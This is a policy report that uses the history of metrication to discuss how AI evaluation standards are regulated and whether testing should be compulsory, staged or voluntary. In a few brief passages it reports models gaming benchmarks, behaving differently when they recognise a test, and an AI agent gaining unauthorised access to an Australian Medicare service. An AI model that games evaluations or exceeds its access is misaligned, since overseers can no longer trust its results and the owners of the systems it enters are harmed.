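# Voluntary, staged or compulsory: what the history of metrication suggests for AI evaluation standards

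## Units, standards and AI evaluations: the background

Metrication is the conversion of a country or an industry from older units of measurement to the metric system, whose modern form is the International System of Units (SI). The older units, such as the foot, the pound and the gallon, are called customary units, or imperial units in Britain and its former colonies. France began converting in the 1790s, and almost every other country followed over the next two centuries. Some governments made metric units compulsory, some followed a timetable, and some left the choice to manufacturers and shoppers. Some countries ended up with both systems in daily use.

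Governments and companies that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a similar decision. Each developer can test its models in its own way, so outsiders often struggle to compare the published results. Shared tests and reporting methods would help, but someone has to decide whether to require them, recommend them or phase them in. Metrication offers an unusually long record of such decisions. Its value as a guide depends on how closely a test score resembles a metre, and judging that requires some terms from both fields.

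### From a shop scale to a constant of nature

A grocer puts apples on a scale and it reads 1.000 kg. The kilogram is the unit, a fixed amount of mass, and the reading gives the mass of the apples as a multiple of it. The customer has reason to trust the reading because an inspector has checked the scale with a test weight. A calibration laboratory compared that test weight with a better one of its own, which it had compared with a weight at the national measurement institute. The institute ties its weights to the international definition of the kilogram.

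Metrologists, who study measurement, call this property traceability. *Metrological traceability*, an entry in the vocabulary kept by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a result as traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference. Each link adds some uncertainty. If the inspector's one-kilogram weight is accurate to 50 milligrams and the scale shows mass in steps of 5 grams, nearly all the uncertainty in the apples' mass comes from the scale. JCGM also warns that traceability guarantees neither that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose nor that there are no mistakes. For example, a traceable scale will still give the wrong weight if the grocer presses on the pan.

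This work lets people compare measurements made far apart. *Metrology in Short* (2025), published by EURAMET, the association of Europe's measurement institutes, describes how the SI links any measurement to any other in the world. A kilogram of apples weighed in Lyon matches a kilogram weighed in Nairobi, even though nobody has brought the two scales together.

The reference at the top of the chain fixes the size of the unit. The metre's reference has changed several times without anyone having to buy a new ruler. According to BIPM's *metre*, a short history from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, the reference in 1889 was a bar of platinum-iridium. In 1960 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, where member governments decide such matters, replaced the bar with a wavelength of light from krypton 86 so that laboratories could reproduce the metre more accurately. In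 1983 it switched to the distance that light travels in a set time. The present definition, given in BIPM's *SI unit*, fixes the speed of light at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second, so a metre is the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The old bar is still stored under the conditions of 1889.

JCGM also allows a measurement procedure to serve as a reference, which matters for any field that has no physical standard like the metre bar and no constant of nature like the speed of light.

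The English word "standard" covers two things for which French has separate words. A measurement standard (*étalon*) is an object or device of known value, such as the laboratory's weight. A documentary standard (*norme*) is a written agreement on how to do something, such as test a scale or convert and round a figure. *U.S. Metrication FAQs*, from the American measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of Handbook 44, which U.S. inspectors use to check commercial scales. Following a documentary standard is voluntary by default. The front matter of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, refers to "the voluntary nature of standards". A legislature can make a standard compulsory by writing it into law.

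A legal requirement is therefore a separate layer, and a unit can be legal without being required. NIST counts a unit as legal if law or regulation either requires or permits it. An American grocer may lawfully sell apples by the pound, which is exactly 0.45359237 kg, so pound and kilogram scales share the same reference. In June 2026, BIPM announced in *Updated SI Brochure clarifies the status of non-SI units* (2026) that its official description of the SI now states explicitly, for the first time, that units outside the system have no special status within it. This clarifies the status of those units within the SI but doesn't change the grocer's legal right to price apples by the pound.

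By the second half of the twentieth century, the countries that argued over metrication were arguing about habit, cost and law. They had no dispute about how long or heavy anything was, since measurements in one system could be converted exactly into the other.

### What an AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do or may harm. In the most common type, a tester gives a model a set of tasks, marks the answers and reports a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare systems.

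These terms do not yet have settled meanings. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise. It notes in a footnote that others often call the single set a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation", as this report does. When NIST, an American agency, announced *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August 2026, it was still asking the public how to define AI testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

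The parts of an evaluation are less contentious. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, analysed many published evaluations and listed what they had in common. An evaluation has a capability of interest, such as legal reasoning, and a task meant to exercise it. It tests a specific version of a model with specific settings, perhaps with tools such as a web browser or calculator and a cap on output length. A prompt turns each test item into an input the model can process, often using a template with instructions or worked examples. A person or program then marks the output, either against an answer key or by judgement, and a formula (the metric) combines the marks into a score. Carro and colleagues warn against confusing the metric with the quality it stands for, because a tester who does so can no longer ask whether the metric was a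 good choice.

Each of these parts is a decision, and honest people decide differently. For example, a hypothetical model might be tested on a hypothetical benchmark of 200 physics problems. Without help, it always solves 100 of them, solves another 60 about half the time and never solves the remaining 40. With a calculator, it would always solve 20 of those 40, because it fails on them only through bad arithmetic.

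A university wants to know how well the model, without a calculator, will serve a student who asks each question once. The model solves the 100 easy problems and, on average, 30 of the 60 uncertain ones, so the university reports 130 out of 200, or 65%. A security agency wants to know what a determined user could get out of the same model, so it supplies a calculator, allows three attempts at each problem and counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. With the calculator, the model is certain to solve 120 problems. Its chance of solving each uncertain problem at least once in three attempts is 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8, which adds 52.5 on average. The agency therefore reports 86%.

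| When a problem counts as solved | No calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| All three attempts are right | 54% | 64% |
| Average over single attempts | 65% | 75% |
| At least one of three attempts is right | 76% | 86% |

The strictest rule would suit a buyer who needs the same correct answer every time. None of the scores in the table is the model's true score, and a newspaper that printed "65%" beside "86%" would make readers think the figures described two different models.

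The grocer's chain of calibrations works because everyone along it is weighing the same quantity, but the university and the agency measured different quantities and called both "accuracy". More data would therefore not close the gap between their results. If the 200 problems are a sample from a larger stock and the university tries each once, its 65% carries a statistical error of about seven percentage points either way, and a bigger sample would shrink only that error. Better statistical methods help with this error too. In its report AI 800-3, NIST fitted a more elaborate statistical model to the results of 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks, and in many cases estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

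In practice the differences are often harder to spot than a calculator. NAAIMES lists several:

- the amount of "reasoning" that the tester allows before an answer;
- the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words (answers can vary even at zero);
- whether the developer's safeguards are on or off;
- the company that hosts the model, since different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

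The NAAIMES guide fixes only some of these. It asks testers always to hold the marking constant across models, but not necessarily the prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model badly reveals little about what that model could do. How strictly to standardise depends on what the tester is trying to learn. An evaluation standard (an agreed document on how to run, score and report an evaluation) can therefore require testers to disclose their choices, as well as making some choices for them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member of the network, has modest hopes for this first guide. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it expects agreement between institutes to make evaluations more comparable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices in the field "are only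 beginning to emerge".

Two testers could agree on every setting and still use a bad test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk its makers say it measures. The effect of the calculator suggests that the physics benchmark may be testing arithmetic as much as physics. A benchmark can also become saturated, which means the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them.

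### Four routes, and two meanings of "voluntary"

Countries have taken four broad routes to the metric system.

- Under compulsory adoption, a law makes the new standard the only one allowed for stated uses.
- Under voluntary adoption, users are free to take up the new standard or leave it.
- Under staged conversion, government and industry change over sector by sector on published dates, often with a cut-off date after which the law forbids the old units for a stated purpose.
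- Under a dual system, both standards stay in lawful use for the same purpose with no end date.

The routes overlap. A voluntary policy that continues long enough without persuading everyone produces a dual system, and a staged conversion may end in compulsion. NIST's *U.S. Metrication* uses a simpler division between top-down and marketplace approaches. Organisations under a top-down approach pay early and benefit promptly. A marketplace approach lets them absorb the cost into normal budgets, but the change takes longer, and people who work in two systems make mistakes in the meantime.

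The main historical dataset on metrication uses "voluntary" to describe a government's choice to adopt the metric system. In a 2011 dissertation, the sociologist Hector Vera listed 196 countries with the year each officially adopted the metric system as its compulsory and exclusive system. He calls an adoption non-voluntary if the metric system arrived under colonial rule (38 countries) or if the country was then part of a larger state from which it later seceded (26 countries). He marks another seven as non-metric. In the remaining 125 countries, the "voluntary" adopters, a sovereign government chose to make metric units compulsory, so shopkeepers there had no more choice than shopkeepers in a colony.

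The United States, which has permitted metric units since 1866 without requiring them, is not among the 125. Vera classes it as non-metric. NIST disputes that label, arguing that the country has been metric since the 1866 law. Citing the 125 as proof that voluntary adoption works would be claiming the opposite of what the evidence shows. From here on, "voluntary adoption" means that users are free to choose.

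The same ambiguity appears in an account of Australia's conversion quoted by The Metric Maven, an enthusiast's blog. The account calls the change "largely voluntary", although an Act of Parliament had committed the nation to it.

The dates in the table need similar caution, since they mark a government's commitment, not what people did afterwards. Mexico's date is 1857, but it did not start enforcing its law until 1896. The United Kingdom's date is 1965, and its road signs still give distances in miles.

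### Which lessons could carry over

Some of the lessons of metrication are about getting many parties to change together. A bolt maker gains little by going metric while its customers still order in inches, but a good deal if they all switch in the same year. Early notice, published dates and help with the cost of new equipment all address that problem, and would do so in much the same way for new standards for paper sizes or electrical plugs. AI developers may face a similar problem, because a company that adopts a stricter way of reporting scores before its rivals do may only look worse than them.

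Other lessons depend on having a stable thing to measure. A plank's length stays the same whether or not the timber merchant knows how the buyer will measure it, but a model may well score higher if its developer has trained it on the benchmark's questions. NAAIMES adds that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Inches convert to centimetres exactly, whereas no conversion factor turns the university's 65% into the agency's 86%. In an undated draft on AI measurement, NIST doubted that anyone could develop a single meaningful measure for all of AI. For each success in the history of metrication, we therefore need to ask how much came from the way people organised the change and how much from the metre being the same for everyone throughout.

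## Where AI evaluation rules stand and what different parties want next

By December 2026, the European Union and California had rules in force on evaluating "frontier" models, the term officials and lawyers use for the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. New York and Illinois had passed laws similar to California's, but these had not yet taken effect. The White House had set up a voluntary testing scheme, and Australia's government had promised a bill.

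The compulsory AI rules require developers to evaluate their models, publish their methods or give an auditor access, but none specifies a test. They mostly leave developers to decide what to measure and how, whereas a compulsory metrication law specifies the units traders must use.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Who chooses the test | Common test or unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluation, adversarial testing, documentation | The developer, though the EU can run its own tests | None named |
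| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 and August 2028) | Providers of AI for listed sensitive uses and regulated products | Testing, stated accuracy | The provider | None named |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published risk framework, summaries of assessments, incident reports | The developer | None named |
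| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | The developer | None named |
| Illinois, SB 315 (main duties from January 2028) | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | The developer | None named |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers who volunteer | Early government access to models | Federal agencies | A classified test of hacking ability |
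| Australia's proposal | Developers of the "most technologically advanced" models | Independent evaluation, risk assessments, incident reports | Undecided | None so far |

### Europe: a duty to test, with the methods to follow

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and another for AI systems that do particular sensitive jobs. The strictest requirements for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* that developers of these models must run evaluations using standardised protocols, try to provoke bad behaviour (adversarial testing) and document the results. The European Commission can demand source code and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training),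 and the Commission's AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties have applied since August 2025, yet the "standardised protocols" hardly exist. Mills notes that the EU has not specified which methods would satisfy the law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of the gap. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code lists four risks to assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. Signatories commit to run evaluations that at least match the state of the art and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. The developer still picks the tests and decides what result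 would make a risk unacceptable. The compulsory duty therefore depends on a voluntary code, and the code depends on a state of the art that the leading developers largely set themselves.

"High-risk" systems include software that sorts job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in a lift. Article 15 of the Act requires providers of these systems to state their accuracy in the instructions for use, along with the metrics used to measure it. The provider chooses the metrics. The same article requires the Commission to work with metrology authorities and others to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so the legislators knew that agreed methods were lacking.

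Companies had expected the high-risk duties to start applying in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason was that Europe's standards bodies were late with the technical standards that were to spell out the duties. A shopkeeper facing a metric cut-off date could at least buy a metric scale, but European companies had been given a deadline before the standards they needed to meet it were finished.

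### Three American states and one template

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its text is in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting later refinements as well as the first training run. A developer that spent 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run and 4 × 10²⁵ on refinements would be covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. Most of the duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

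Such a company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this.

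The framework has to describe the thresholds at which the company would consider a capability dangerous, but the company sets them. Suppose one developer considers a model dangerous once it can break into half of 40 practice networks, and another does so once a panel of security experts judges the model to be as good as a professional. Each tests its latest model, finds that it falls below its own threshold and publishes a summary. Both have done what the law requires, but a reader of the summaries can't tell which model is better at hacking.

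In the findings at the head of the Act, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but objected that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The Act made reporting mandatory but standardised only the list of topics that the reporting must cover.

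Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments to align it with California's SB 53 (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the Act. New York might therefore be able to add detail about evaluation without passing another statute.

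Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the law firm Latham & Watkins identifies as the first such requirement in the United States. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley sees a broader move from transparency to verification.

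Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks and reports, which means checking whether the developer has a framework, follows it and publishes what it should. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and may read unredacted documents, but has no duty to test the model. A shop inspector with the same duties would check that a grocer weighs apples by the grocer's own written method, but would not have to test the scales with a known weight.

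Within that limit, the rules on independence are strict. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments. Researchers could then collect every developer's results automatically, though the results would still come from different tests.

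These laws do share one unit, the number of operations used in training. Legislators in Brussels and three state capitals have relied on it, and it works across companies and borders because an operation is much the same everywhere. But it measures only the computation that went into a model, and two models trained with 10²⁶ operations can differ widely in what they can do. Better methods may also let a later model match an earlier one's abilities with fewer operations. The California legislature allowed for this by ordering the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

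Congress could still override the states. In June 2026, a bipartisan group released a discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### A common test that outsiders cannot see

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking only advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

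A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Every step is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no power to require a licence or clearance before release.

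In early August, an official told reporters that the agencies had finished the framework by its deadline and that talks on next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

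The only scheme in the table with a common test is also the only voluntary one. The agencies could run every model they receive through the same tasks with the same settings and rank the results, which nobody can do with the frameworks that California's developers publish. Under the order, whether a model is "covered" also depends on its measured capabilities, whereas under the state laws it depends on the number of operations used in training. But the public will not see the tasks and may never see the scores. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) stress how much the order sets up despite being "voluntary in form", including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-run window for review before release. A later president or Congress that wanted compulsory testing could build on these.

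### Australia's promise

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government responded on November 10, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the main requirements are risk assessments, security controls during development and use, third-party evaluation, incident reports and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks.

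Much of Australia's plan is undecided. The government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, without a numerical threshold that companies could check themselves against. In July, *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027* (Sinha and Maguire, 2026) reported that the bill would come early in 2027. By November, the government had not set a date (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026) or specified the penalties (Mills, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, 2026). If Parliament passes the bill as described, Australia will require an outsider to evaluate the model itself, which is more than Illinois requires of its auditors.

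### "Require independent testing by a set date"

Australian Prime Minister Albanese made the general case for government action in his July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*. He argued that no government can stop AI, but that "the fact that we cannot stop change, does not render us powerless". Australian officials have since cited the Medicare breach as evidence that voluntary frameworks are not enough. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker defended state action by saying that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

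One argument for compulsion is that developers profit from reassuring results and, under most current rules, can pick tests likely to produce them. An evaluator with no stake in the model lacks that motive. But no developer wants to be the first to submit to a strict outside evaluator, and a law that binds them all from the same day removes the disadvantage of going first. A published start date also gives evaluators a reason to hire and train staff. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit requirement. California's legislators had already found voluntary reporting by developers inconsistent.

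Some advocates want independent assessment but would keep it voluntary. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under the federal order the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors. She proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on funding from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and developers could still decline to take part. Liu accepts that the extra step would add time and expense.

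Setting a date for compulsory evaluation requires someone to decide what must happen on it. Australia, like the EU, has not said which methods would satisfy its mandate. A developer could meet a bare duty to undergo "independent evaluation" by hiring an undemanding evaluator with an easy test. Supporters can answer that legislators could fix the evaluator's independence now and the method later, and that even an outsider with imperfect tests is harder to influence than the developer's own staff. That answer is reasonable, but Australia would then get independent reports before their results could be compared.

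### "Keep testing voluntary while the science matures"

The Trump administration defends voluntary testing mainly on economic and strategic grounds. The order credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of a planned AI order, saying that he did not want to hinder America's lead in AI, according to the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The White House says it cooperates with industry, in contrast to what it calls the Biden administration's top-down approach, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

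There is also a scientific case for waiting, which does not depend on caring about American leadership. Evaluation practice is young, as NIST acknowledges. If a legislature wrote today's best benchmark into law, every leading model might score near the top within a year while companies kept spending money to pass it. Agencies running a voluntary scheme can replace an outdated test without asking a legislature. They may also learn more, since a company that shares an unreleased model in confidence, with no threat of a fine, has less reason to hide the model's weaknesses. The federal scheme went from signature to completed framework in about two months, which few statutes could match.

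If the objection is that tests are too immature to require, it will no longer apply once they improve, and people could agree in advance how much improvement would be enough. The wish to avoid slowing the industry could last indefinitely, because a government can always have a lead to protect or a rival to catch. The order sets no condition under which testing would become compulsory, so in metrication's terms it is a voluntary policy with no conversion date.

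A voluntary testing scheme that every leading developer joins may reveal more than a badly enforced law, but the developer with the most to hide can stay out. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for what it still allows companies to release. Confidentiality is another problem, because outsiders must trust that the agencies are independent. Mills cites an Associated Press report that staff at NIST's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

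### "Trust but verify": disclosure first, tighter rules later

In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the approach behind SB 53 and advise California on carrying it out. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that "responding prematurely risks entrenching ineffective policies", but waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. They argue that the danger of waiting is no longer hypothetical, since models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

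Singer and colleagues would resolve the dilemma with a law designed first to produce evidence. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use the findings to write better rules. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that could fully automate AI research.

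This position is the closest of those here to a staged conversion, and it has already spread to two more states. It also requires little of evaluation science, which cannot yet deliver much. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, a developer that the law covers, and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. Both know the subject well, but readers may want to consider these jobs when judging the writers' confidence in companies' expertise.

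A weakness of the plan is that, unlike a staged metrication, it has no timetable. California has committed only to yearly reviews of its definitions and yearly reports. Disclosure could become permanent simply because nobody had to decide otherwise, much as a voluntary metric policy can turn into a lasting dual system.

The other weakness is that the evidence would be hard to combine. If ten developers each describe a private test in their own terms, legislators would learn which risks the companies examine and how thoroughly, which is useful, but little about which models are more dangerous. California could reduce this problem with little effort by asking every developer to disclose the same settings, such as the number of attempts and the tools allowed, without telling them which test to use.

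### "Evaluations are not standards"

Officials and companies discuss AI evaluations as though they were standards or could readily become them. The other three camps take this for granted, but Abdu and Jacobs (2026) question it in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. They emphasise that a documentary standard is technical, rests on consensus among subject experts, and often draws legitimacy from approval by a recognised body. An AI evaluation may be technical without the other two qualities. For example, a company can write one in a month, run it on its own model and publish the score.

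Abdu and Jacobs argue that evaluations are "standing in for standards" as the main tool of AI governance short of legislation, and that this moves authority to people who have not earned it. The companies that make and sell AI are also "key players in designing and promoting AI evaluations", and use the results in marketing and policy debates. A score looks like a neutral measurement, so readers forget that somebody chose the task for a reason. AI engineers end up making decisions that specialists in consumer protection, civil rights or privacy would once have made. Abdu and Jacobs mention a public leaderboard on which visitors can tick boxes for "Ethics" and "Fairness", and the headlines about OpenAI's GPT-4 passing the bar exam, though a lawyer's job is very different from sitting an exam.

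Governments have encouraged the confusion. In 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work. The Australian government has since called its proposals "Australian AI Standards" legislation, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*, although no one has yet settled what the legislation's evaluations will consist of.

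If a standard gets its authority from consensus among the right experts, they should agree on what it requires before anyone designs the test. For example, people who understand employment discrimination would first settle what a fair hiring tool must do, and engineers would then build an evaluation to match. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer defines the danger, chooses the test and reports the result, and the state mainly checks that the developer does what it said it would. The federal order assigns the test to intelligence and security officials instead, but they work in secret, which is also far from open consensus.

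Acting on this view takes time. Europe tried to have its standards bodies write standards for high-risk systems before the duties applied, and had to postpone the duties. A recognised body also doesn't guarantee independence, since companies can send their own experts to its committees. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that standards and evaluations have long been entangled in other technical fields, and they say that the aptness of the metaphor is not the issue. Their argument is strongest as a warning about official endorsement. A legislature that adopts a benchmark because it is available turns the benchmark author's choices into public policy, even if nobody with relevant expertise agreed to them.

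### Four questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about whether compulsion works. Albanese and Pritzker expect that developers will not submit to outside scrutiny consistently until the law makes them. The White House expects voluntary cooperation to provide enough access without a law. AI regulation is too recent to show who is right, since Europe's duties for general-purpose AI are less than two years old and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Metrication has a much longer record, which includes governments that used compulsion, persuasion or a mix of the two.

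A second issue is whether a unit for AI capability exists, or could. The drafters of metrication laws already had the metre, so they could argue about dates and fines. If there is no such unit for hacking skill or fairness, a law can still require developers to test and report, but it cannot make their results comparable. Abdu and Jacobs doubt that current scores measure what people think they measure. The federal agencies have assumed that a threshold is possible for at least hacking ability.

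People also disagree about whether a test stays useful once it is compulsory. A company whose release date depends on a score has a strong reason to train its model for that score, and models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Keeping a benchmark classified offers some protection, but it also prevents outsiders from finding the benchmark's faults. Singer and colleagues avoid part of the problem by requiring disclosure but no particular result, though a developer that chooses its own test can still choose one on which its model does well.

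A final question is whether different governments can share rules. The European Union presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the same model falls below California's threshold. Even the three states with a common template may diverge. California and Illinois both let a developer meet state duties by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. California judges equivalence by incident reporting, while Illinois also insists that the federal rule require independent audits. A federal reporting scheme without audits could therefore satisfy California but not Illinois.

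## Countries that made the metric system compulsory by law

Almost every country that uses the metric system has passed a law requiring it. Vera (2011), in *The Social Life of Measures*, concluded that no large part of any population gave up its old units before its government decided to make the metre, litre and kilogram the only legal ones. Scientists and some technical trades did switch voluntarily.

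Mahavir Tyagi, an Indian member of parliament, explained the reason for compulsion in a debate of August 1960 (Parliament of India, 1960). People use weights and measures to exchange things with one another, he argued, so a new system can work "only if one local market as a whole adopts it". Suppose a draper sells cloth at 10 rupees a metre while the next stall sells the same cloth at 9.50 rupees a yard. The draper's cloth is cheaper, at about 9.14 rupees a yard, but a customer who doesn't convert the price will think it dearer. Each seller therefore does better to wait for the others to change first. A law that sets a date for everyone to change removes this reason to wait, and it means the makers of scales and weights can be sure that someone will buy the new ones.

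This is the best argument for compulsion, in AI evaluation as in metrication, because it holds even when everyone wants the new standard to succeed. A law may therefore be necessary, but several governments that passed one found that it was not enough.

### What Vera counted

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures stopped tracking the spread of the metric system in the early 1970s. When Vera asked it for figures in 2010, an official suggested Wikipedia. Vera instead compiled his own list by checking older surveys against legislation and writing to national agencies. Of the 196 countries on the list, 125 (64%) are sovereign adopters, 38 (19%) are colonial cases, 26 (13%) are seceded states and 7 (4%) are non-metric.

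Vera dates each country's adoption by the first law that made the metric system compulsory, so Russia's date is 1918, although metric units had been legal there since 1899. He doubts that anyone could date the change in people's habits, since a country may use metric units in weather reports long before it uses them in markets. Some of his dates also need checking. He gives 1954 for India, but Parliament passed the compulsory Act in 1956.

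The list shows how rarely countries reversed compulsion, though not how well it worked. No former colony has dropped the metric system since independence, even where new rulers were eager to remove other foreign customs. In Libya, which got the metric system from Italy, Muammar Qaddafi renamed the months but kept the kilogram. The main exceptions came early, in parts of Europe that Napoleon's armies had occupied. The metric system had made some progress in the larger cities there but little elsewhere, and the authorities who took over when the French left returned to the old measures for some years.

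Samoa, one of the seven countries without a compulsory metric law, has a 1960 ordinance that allows only imperial measures, an official there told Vera. The official said that the ministry let traders use both systems until it could write a new law, but that it had not found the money and few people on the islands had the expertise. A small state may therefore fail to adopt a standard for reasons unrelated to the standard's merits.

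### France: two retreats before the law held

In their lists of grievances in 1789, many French communities complained that weights and measures varied from place to place and that local lords controlled them. They wanted the same measures everywhere. The metric system, which the revolutionary government enacted in 1795, offered this but was poorly received. Giunta (2023), in *Metrication in France and Beyond*, draws on the historian Ken Alder to explain why. Scientists had added a standard taken from nature, decimal divisions and invented names, which the communities hadn't asked for and which appealed mainly to other scientists.

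Decimals make calculation easier but can make quantities harder to divide evenly. A third of a twelve-inch foot is four inches, whereas a third of a metre is a recurring decimal, 33.33... centimetres. Many French people had never used a decimal point. Alder also argues that the old measures suited the way people thought about work. The area a labourer could clear in a day depended on the land, which a uniform unit of area did not reflect.

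A French law required metric units in land sales and building contracts. Artisans kept measuring and buying materials in the old units, then converted the figures for official documents. Even the Paris office of weights and measures once invoiced a shipment of metric standards by the pound. Scientists, however, were routinely using the new units by 1799.

In November 1800 the French government ordered the whole country to use the metric system from the following September. To make the change easier to accept, the order let people call the new units by old names. A kilogram could be called a "pound", though it was about twice as heavy as the old pound. A customer who asked for a pound of flour could then mean either amount.

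Napoleon's government relaxed the rules further in 1812. Its decree declared that the units would not change but allowed whatever multiples and divisions of them best met people's needs. It also required the interior ministry to supply instruments marked in both metric and customary measures. In 1816, after the monarchy returned, the government abolished the metric system for everyday business.

French legislators tried again in July 1837. Their law gave two and a half years' notice, tolerating the non-decimal divisions until January 1, 1840, and making the decimal metric system the only legal one from that day. This time the system took hold, 45 years after the first law. France had spent much of the interval making concessions to the old units.

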